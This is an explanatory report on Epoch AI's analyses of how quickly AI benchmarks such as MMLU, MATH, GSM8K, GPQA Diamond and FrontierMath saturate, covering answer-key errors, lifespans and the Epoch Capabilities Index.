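# Epoch AI's analyses of how fast AI benchmarks saturate

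## What saturation means and where Epoch's scores come from

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model could get by answering correctly, which is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that researchers can no longer use it to tell which model is better.

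Epoch AI is a research institute that collects AI test scores in a public database, publishes short analyses of them, and builds its own benchmarks. Several of its publications are about how long a new benchmark stays useful. The answer depends heavily on the definition of saturation and the source of the scores.

### Five benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, September 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

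MATH followed in March 2021, with 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The model must produce a final answer, such as a fraction, that matches the key exactly, so guessing rarely works. The first language models tested on it scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) extrapolated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40% through size alone, which they called impractical.

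GSM8K, from October 2021, is much easier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with about 1,000 reserved for the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Only the final number is graded, and a guess is almost never right.

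GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) covers biology, chemistry and physics. MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond* dates it to 20 November 2023. GPQA Diamond, its hardest subset, has 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts PhD experts at 65% and skilled non-experts with web access at 34%. The questions were expensive to make. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that many experts reviewed each question and tried out one another's.

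FrontierMath, which Epoch introduced in late 2024, is its own benchmark of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The designers tried to make the problems "guessproof", according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), so guessing should score close to zero. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch discloses.

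### From floor to ceiling on MMLU

MMLU scores followed the usual course of a steep rise and then a plateau. In the 2020 paper, the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, which is what guessing would give, and the largest scored 43.9%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-4 at 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o at 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in 2025. The score rose 42.5 points from the largest GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only 3.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Since 2024, all frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) have scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

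The curve flattens below 100% because part of the answer key is faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The experts checked in turn whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. More than 9% of the sampled questions failed at least one check. Weighting the results by subject size gave an estimated error rate of 6.49% for the full test. Some errors came from careless copying. In College Chemistry, for instance, software had split long questions so that part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.

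Subtracting 6.49% from 100% gives a ceiling of about 93.5%, and Lee concludes that nobody can score much above 93% without cheating. That ceiling is a good but rough guide, because a model can still match the answer key on some faulty questions. It may answer a badly worded question as the key expects, or pick a wrongly keyed option by luck. A model that matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions and all of the sound ones would score about 95%. Memorisation could raise the score further. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones, and they suspect that the models had seen those questions in training.

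Errors in questions also distort comparisons between models that score well below the maximum. In virology, where 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set but tied for first on the questions without faults.

In an early analysis of FrontierMath, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be on the safe side. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and dropped 12, which left 338. Until then, any estimate of how much room models had left to improve on FrontierMath was based on an error rate that was far too low.

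### Four meanings of saturation

Some people call a benchmark saturated once models match human experts, but that threshold depends on which humans are tested. On MMLU, crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, while the paper estimated that experts would score 89.8%, a figure that was partly an "educated guess" where exam statistics were missing. The human scores for MATH come from six university students who each tried 20 problems. They range from 40% for a student who disliked mathematics to 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A benchmark can also remain useful after models pass the human baseline. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimisation problems, where a better solution than the best human one is still worth measuring.

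Others pick a fixed score, such as 90%, so anyone can look up when a model first passed it. But 90% is within about four points of the ceiling on MMLU and at least eight points below it on GSM8K, where Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of problems have serious errors. On the first version of FrontierMath, a model that did all the mathematics correctly might never have reached 90%.

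Another option is to measure how far scores are from the ceiling set by errors in the answer key. This is closer to what people usually want to know, but someone must first audit the key, and MMLU's audit came almost four years after its publication.

In the last, statistical meaning, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, uses this meaning but also requires the scores to be near the ceiling. If they are close together but not near the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. FrontierMath in its first months shows why the added condition matters, because it could barely separate some models even though nearly all of its range was left. In Epoch AI's results, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 scored 0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini scored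 1% or 2%.

How much to allow for chance is a judgement. Lee suggests that differences among MMLU scores between 88% and 93% could be random noise. Chance in the selection of questions cannot explain them, because with 14,079 questions the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is only about a quarter of a percentage point at a score of 90%. Differences in prompting and in how models answer MMLU's faulty questions are more likely causes.

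Two of these meanings conflict on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI tested the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers), and it scored 76%. PhD experts scored 65%, so the benchmark was saturated by the human standard. But it continued to distinguish between models for some time. In the summer of 2025, Epoch measured Claude Opus 4.1 at 73% and Grok 4 at 87%, both above the experts, and the gap between them was more than three and a half times its standard error.

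By September 2026, the top three models on *GPQA Diamond* had scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% in tests run by Vals AI, an evaluation company. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so first and third place were about one and a half questions apart. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

### Epoch's database and its two short formats

Epoch's writers mostly use "saturated" without defining a threshold. The essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, for example, describes GPQA as "clearly saturated" but gives no cut-off. How far such a judgment represents Epoch's institutional view depends on where it was published.

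The Benchmarking Hub is Epoch's public database of scores. It opened in November 2024 with two tests, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 (the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels). Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced an overhaul the following February. Readers can now open the logs of many of Epoch's runs to see what a model wrote and how the software graded it.

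Epoch publishes much of its analysis in two short formats. A Data Insight presents one trend, usually as a chart, with the data, the method and a list of limitations. A Gradient Update is a newsletter essay. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) describes the series as less formal than a full-length paper, and Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page states that the posts reflect their authors' views and that Epoch does not necessarily endorse them. Data Insights carry no such disclaimer. Epoch published 36 Data Insights and 37 Gradient Updates in 2025, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (Epoch AI, 2025). The essay that declared GPQA saturated is a Gradient Update, so that conclusion is its author's judgement. Anyone can check the scores behind such judgements in the Hub.

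### How Epoch gets its scores

Some scores in the Hub come from Epoch's own tests and others from outside leaderboards. Of the five benchmarks above, Epoch itself runs GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and the hardest level of MATH. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The list does not include MMLU or GSM8K among the internal tests. For coding tests such as Aider Polyglot, and for the common-sense test SimpleBench, Epoch copies results from the official leaderboards and relies on their maintainers for accuracy.

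In its own tests, Epoch AI uses the same documented settings for every model. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, then reports the average score with a standard error. The Hub's FAQ doesn't give the number of runs for FrontierMath. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from using a small set of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that gets 85% right has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the choice of questions alone.

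A GPQA answer gets no credit unless it ends in the required format, so a few weak models score below the 25% expected from guessing. Yi-34B-Chat, for example, averaged 15%. Epoch AI also warns that test questions, particularly those in MATH Level 5, may have been in models' training data, and that small changes to the prompt can affect scores.

Evaluators have no standard prompt, even for a test as simple as GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found that they word the question differently and choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Epoch also checked whether the GPQA Diamond scores that companies announce at launch agree with independent ones. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested itself and collected the developer's score from release papers, blog posts or documentation. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used a third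 party's result that Mistral endorsed. For each model, Epoch then used a z-test to check whether the gap between the two scores was larger than the standard error of its own score would explain.

All eight passed. Developers reported higher scores than Epoch measured in six of the eight cases, but the average difference across all eight was only about 0.7 points. The largest excess was for Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% reported and 67% measured. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 86.4% reported and 84.8% measured, and Grok 4 had 87.5% and 87%.

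This is decent evidence against gross inflation, but it cannot rule out mild inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points to fail. The test is also lenient because Epoch's standard error includes the luck of which questions are on the benchmark, even though both scores come from the same 198 questions and that luck affects them alike. Epoch also notes that it checked only one model per developer, on a single benchmark, and that the comparison doesn't protect against a bias in its own method.

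Larger gaps occur outside that sample. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. That model would have failed the z-test. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not find the exact cause, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

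## How long benchmarks lasted, from MMLU to FrontierMath

Epoch AI has estimated how long benchmarks last, but it has not published a measurement behind those estimates. In a Data Insight on interpreting its capability index, Epoch writes that "benchmarks tend to saturate within 1-3 years". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, gives "years or even months" instead. Both statements explain why Epoch wanted a way to join benchmarks together, and neither comes with a list of benchmarks or a threshold for saturation. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, gave a shorter estimate on its podcast in May 2026, saying that most benchmarks last months and the really good ones last a year or two.

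A benchmark that lasts 30 months is consistent with the Data Insight but not with Ho's remark. Published scores for MMLU, MATH, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath allow a rough check of both claims.

### Five lifespans

The table below counts the months from each benchmark's launch to the first dated score above 85%, and then above 90%. The MMLU scores come from Lee, who lists only OpenAI models. For MATH, Akhtar and colleagues give scores on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. Epoch's data cover GSM8K, the early scores on FrontierMath, and GPQA Diamond up to July 2025. The GPQA Diamond score above 90% comes from Vals AI, which had published it by September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. "At most" means that an earlier model may have passed the threshold first.

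| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | First dated score above 85% | Months | First dated score above 90% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 30 | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, April 2025) | at most 55 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 99.2% (o3, April 2025) | at most 49 | same score | at most 49 |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 54% (LLaMA-65B, Feb 2023) | 92% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 17 | same score | 17 |
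| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 31% (GPT-4, June 2023 version) | 87% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 20 | 95.45% (by Sept 2026) | at most 34 |
| FrontierMath | Nov 2024 | 2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 94% (by Sept 2026) | at most 22 | same score | at most 22 |

At the 85% threshold, four of the five benchmarks fall within Epoch's range of one to three years. The exception is MATH, at 49 months. That figure is probably too high, because Greg Burnham said on the podcast that o1 completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks when it came out. But OpenAI released the first preview of o1 in September 2024, which would still give MATH 42 months. None of the five saturated within a year of launch, so they don't support "months for most of them". However, these are famous benchmarks, and one that saturated in four months would have had little time to become famous.

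Raising the threshold from 85% to 90% increases MMLU's lifespan from two and a half years to as much as four and a half. The true lifespan at 90% is probably somewhat shorter, since another company's model may have passed 90% before GPT-4.1 did. If that happened during 2024, MMLU lasted between 40 and 51 months at that threshold.

The choice between an 85% and a 90% threshold makes such a difference on MMLU because both lie on the flat part of the curve. A score of 85% is already 88% of the way from guessing to MMLU's ceiling of about 93.5%, and 90% is 95% of the way. On GSM8K the choice makes no difference, because GPT-4 passed both thresholds at once.

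### The climb on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose fastest in the second half of 2024. Epoch AI measured 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, six points above guessing, and 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. By December 2024, o1 had reached 76%, so scores had risen about as much in six months as in the previous twelve. Progress then slowed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 84% in March 2025 and Grok 4 scoring 87% in July.

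The top score on FrontierMath rose fastest late in the period. In Epoch's tests, it rose from about 2% in autumn 2024 to 9% with o1 that December, 19% with o4-mini in April 2025, and 25% to 27% with GPT-5 in August, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 was set to do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. It puts the score at the start of that year at 2%, or 24% after OpenAI announced o3, so the rise over 2025 was 39 or 17 points depending on whether the announced o3 score is counted. Epoch measured only 10% for the version of o3 released in April 2025.

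GPT-5.4 Pro set the next high score, 50%. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that score and says the FrontierMath team expected the benchmark to saturate in the next year or two. Models reached 94% in well under a year.

Part of the rise from 50% to 94% comes from repairs to the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was on the first version. If the errors that Epoch's review flagged left only two-thirds of the problems sound, a perfect mathematician would have scored around 67% on that version, so 50% was already three-quarters of the maximum. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 essay by Burnham that estimated less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the rest were probably impossible for any model to get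 right because the answer key was wrong.

Todd's 94% almost certainly refers to the corrected version of June 2026, since such a score would have been nearly impossible on the original version. It is less clear which problems the score covers. The corrected set has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate level to work for advanced graduate students, and 43 research-level problems in Tier 4. If the score covers all 338, about 20 problems remained unsolved. If it covers only Tiers 1–3, many Tier 4 problems could still have been unsolved.

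Epoch AI's audit found faults in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. According to Epoch, the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, while in Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7. Epoch therefore removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems, compared with 4% of the faulty ones in the lower tiers.

OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, so a high score from an OpenAI model is weaker evidence than the same score from a competitor, even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. However, when the corrected version came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in the lead. Anthropic has no such access, so OpenAI's access probably does not explain most of the rise. The 94% score may still be an OpenAI model's, because Epoch found GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks that September.

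### Are lifespans getting shorter?

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation also writes that a benchmark's chance of lasting more than a year is "shrinking fast". The table only weakly supports this trend. The two oldest benchmarks lasted longest, but GSM8K, from 2021, passed 85% in 17 months, faster than GPQA Diamond, which came out two years later. FrontierMath, newer still, may have lasted longer than either.

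A benchmark's lifespan also depends on when it was published. GPT-4 passed 85% on both MMLU and GSM8K in the same month, so MMLU's lifespan is 13 months longer only because Hendrycks and colleagues published it 13 months earlier. With so few benchmarks, such accidents of timing can easily create or hide a trend.

A larger count would have a different problem, because it would leave out benchmarks that are still unsaturated and so have no lifespan yet. In December 2026, a benchmark from January 2025 can enter the average only if it lasted less than two years. Slower ones from the same month are missing, so recent lifespans look short whether or not benchmarks are actually saturating faster. In autumn 2025, for example, Epoch AI charted five benchmarks, and only GPQA Diamond had a score above 85%. The best scores on the others were 84.9% on the programming test Aider Polyglot, 66% on a test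 of visual physics, 62% on the common-sense test SimpleBench, and about 25% on FrontierMath. An average lifespan calculated then would have included only GPQA Diamond's 20 months. Medical researchers usually handle this problem by recording patients who are alive when a trial ends as surviving "at least so many months", and unsaturated benchmarks can be recorded the same way.

The way designers choose tasks has the opposite effect. Burnham said on the podcast that it used to be "too easy" to make a benchmark on which models started at zero, and that designers now have to be cleverer. He recommends trying a task on a current model before building a benchmark around it. This leaves models almost the whole scale to climb on a new benchmark. Scores on FrontierMath started at about 2%, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU at launch. Low starting scores aren't entirely new, though, since MATH also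 started below 7%. If designers keep making their tasks harder, benchmark lifespans can hold steady even while AI progress speeds up.

Some benchmarks are also partly saturated before they are published, so a lifespan counted from the publication date is too short. MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with the evaluation organisation METR, asks a model to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, its main engineer, said on the podcast that he had meant it to be really hard. By the time of the recording, before the release, models had saturated many of the tasks from the early phase of the project. The hardest task that a model could definitely do was rebuilding a program of about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks.

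### Why benchmarks ran out so quickly

In a 2025 Gradient Update, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain argue that benchmark designers underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most researchers working on language models around 2016 did not imagine them doing economically useful work, so they may have deliberately chosen simple tasks as inexpensive stand-ins for real ones. Ho and Denain were mainly explaining why benchmark scores had outpaced AI's practical effects, but their argument also accounts for benchmarks' short lifespans, since models have little room to improve on a simple task.

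This explanation fits GSM8K's grade-school word problems much better than FrontierMath's problems, which were neither cheap nor simple. The part about underestimating progress still applies, because even the people who built FrontierMath expected it to last longer.

Burnham's explanation is that AI ability has come in jumps, each of which saturated a group of benchmarks at once. Around the time of GPT-4, models could do the easier question-answering and language tasks. Reasoning models then saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and more recently coding agents began to complete software tasks that designers had thought were hard. The table fits this fairly well, since GPT-4 passed 85% on both MMLU and GSM8K, and scores on GPQA Diamond rose most steeply with o1.

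A jump in model capability affects more benchmarks when they are alike. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's Burnham describes a common recipe of text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can produce within several hours. He considers it obsolete. Benchmarks built this way may cover different subjects, but a model that gets better at long text-based reasoning is likely to improve on all of them.

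GPQA is Burnham's example of a benchmark that survived a jump in AI capabilities. It appeared before reasoning models, and he dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its launch. This is a few months later than the date based on the 85% threshold. He says it lasted because of the expensive expert review, which let the authors check, for example, that a chemistry question was hard for a physicist.

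This is plausible, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish it. Models took at least 42 months to pass 85% on MATH, whose problems were taken from existing school competitions. Experts wrote and reviewed FrontierMath's problems, yet by Burnham's dating it lasted no longer than GPQA, and more than 40% of its problems had to be corrected or removed.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests several of these ideas on a larger sample. Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports by major AI developers. The study measures how saturated each benchmark was at one point in time, but not how long saturation took.

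For each benchmark, the researchers divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models score the same and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results.

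On MATH-500, the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error, calculated using the square root of 500 (about 22), is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The study counts 0.7 or above as high saturation and 0.9 or above as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The count of 29 is sensitive to the number of questions used in the formula. With all 500 questions included, the standard error on MATH-500 falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which is in the study's "low" category. Akhtar and colleagues tested this change across their whole sample. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. They note that most moved just one category. The index is therefore decent for ranking benchmarks by saturation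 but poor for counting how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, although the study's definition of saturation requires them to be near the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 while its top models score around 79%, which the researchers call stagnation. The study lists GPQA Diamond's top five scores as 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions, the formula gives about 0.88, or high saturation, but the best models later gained almost eight points.

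Older benchmarks were more saturated, but not by much. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Age did have a consistent effect in a regression that controlled for the other properties. The percentages, which are the closest thing to an outside check on Epoch's figure, suggest that many benchmarks saturate within two years, as Epoch would expect, but that almost half are still unsaturated after five. Some of those old benchmarks may look unsaturated only because nobody has run the newest models on them, and Akhtar and colleagues list outdated leaderboards among the study's limitations.

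Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the index is calculated using the number of questions. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models gives a lower index.

The results tend to support Burnham's view on expert curation. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, had remained unsaturated for years. But crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the researchers say age may still explain part of the difference.

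Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list the idea that private test sets protect benchmarks as a myth the study disproves. That claim is too strong, because the study compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones and could easily have missed a real effect. Keeping questions private can stop models from memorising the answers, but models can still get better at the task. On FrontierMath, models went from 2% to 94% in under two years, even though nearly all the problems were private.

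## How Epoch compares models after a benchmark is used up

### The gains of GPT-4 and GPT-5

In a 2025 Data Insight on GPT-5, Epoch AI compared generations of models without a shared benchmark by measuring how much each gained on the tests of its own time. It picked benchmarks widely cited in the field between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and others from the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, looking especially for tests on which the older model had struggled. It then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's.

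GPT-4 and GPT-5 both made large gains over their predecessors. GPT-4 beat GPT-3 by more than 40 points on MMLU. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a US mathematics competition, GPT-5 scored 91% and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 7%. Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4 when it made the comparison, so it called gains like this a loose lower bound. Epoch later listed the original at 1%, which raises the gain from 84 points to 90.

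Epoch concedes that the choice of benchmarks was subjective. The method also gives a rise from 50% to 55% the same weight as a rise from 90% to 95%, although the second is arguably harder and more significant. The comparison also has a selection effect, because a test on which the old model did badly leaves the new one plenty of room to improve. It is good evidence that both generations were large advances, but it can't show which was larger.

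No single test covers the whole range of ability from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. By then, o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. Harder tests can't distinguish between very weak models, which would all score 0% on FrontierMath however much they differed. METR's time horizon, however, does cover all three of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. It measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

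### One scale for models and benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote, offers a more systematic solution. Epoch AI uses models that took several tests to link those tests together, then places every model and every benchmark on one scale. The formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1, and 98% if the slope is 4.

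The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

Epoch AI fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts all 255 numbers together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

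The data alone can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Epoch therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1.

GPT-4, for example, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, so GSM8K must be well below its capability and the OTIS Mock AIME well above it. This links LLaMA-65B, which scored 54% on GSM8K, to GPT-5, which scored about 90% on the OTIS Mock AIME, even though those two models have neither test in common. The link is weak, however, because a score of 1% shows that a test is too hard but not by how much. The other models that Epoch lists with both scores have the same problem, with at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the OTIS Mock AIME, so most of the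 connection has to come from tests of intermediate difficulty.

The fit gives the original GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. Among models that were the best when released, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public, regularly updated version of this work. Epoch AI rescaled it so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit on the paper's scale equal to about 24 ECI points. An early version covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks. By September 2026, Epoch AI was reporting scores for 264 models, based on 59 benchmarks.

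The index also corrects for guessing and for faulty answer keys. Epoch rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and scores on tests with a known error rate so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. On Tiers 1–3 of the first FrontierMath, where 43% of the problems were faulty, GPT-5's 27% therefore counts as about 47%.

### What the formula implies for lifespans

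Epoch AI notes that a steep curve suggests a benchmark will saturate quickly, but it does not put a number of years on this. The formula allows a rough estimate, which is an illustration and not an Epoch result. The curve σ(x) passes 10% at x = −2.197 and 90% at x = 2.197, so a model has to gain 4.39/α units of capability to get from one score to the other. If the best models gain g units a year, then

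years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (α × g).

With a slope of 4 and the paper's growth of 0.55 units a year, the estimate is two years. Varying only the growth rate across its confidence interval gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 years. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Slope | Growth per year | Score range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.55 | 10% to 90% | 2.0 |
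| Growth twice as fast | 4 | 1.10 | 10% to 90% | 1.0 |
| Wider spread of difficulty | 2 | 0.55 | 10% to 90% | 4.0 |
| Harder start | 4 | 0.55 | 2% to 90% | 2.8 |
| Much harder start | 4 | 0.55 | 0.1% to 90% | 4.1 |

A slope of 4 is realistic, since the slopes in Epoch AI's *Methodology* convert to roughly 2 in the paper's units for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 5 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The original values are 0.08 and 0.21 per index point. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

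Designers can extend a benchmark's life with harder or more varied tasks. Raising the difficulty by 0.55 units delays saturation by a year, whatever the slope. But the extra time comes while scores are very low. A benchmark that starts at 0.1% takes more than two years to reach 10%, and a few hundred questions could barely distinguish models for much of that time.

A benchmark with more varied tasks gives useful scores for longer, but the differences between models' scores are smaller. Half a year of progress raises a score from 50% to 75% when the slope is 4, but only to 63% when it is 2. A benchmark with the shallower slope therefore needs more questions to tell two successive models apart.

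### Faster growth since 2024

These estimates assume steady growth, but Epoch has found that growth sped up. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI used software to fit two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and to find where the lines met, which was April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the paper's threshold of 2 for declaring an acceleration.

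Epoch tested the method on simulated data in which growth never changed, and the method still flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the record. Epoch recommends the method for spotting possible accelerations that need further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth on the index at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses models released up to December 2025, describes this as a 90% acceleration. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis and warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Even the original GPT-4, from March 2023, has an interval of 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than two years of growth at the earlier rate.

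In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* ran a stronger test using eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve just because it is flexible enough to match past data.

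Epoch tested whether progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. However, there was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

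Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models. This jump probably explains why the earlier method put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models. That method required its two lines to meet, so it could only approximate a jump by having the line turn upwards early.

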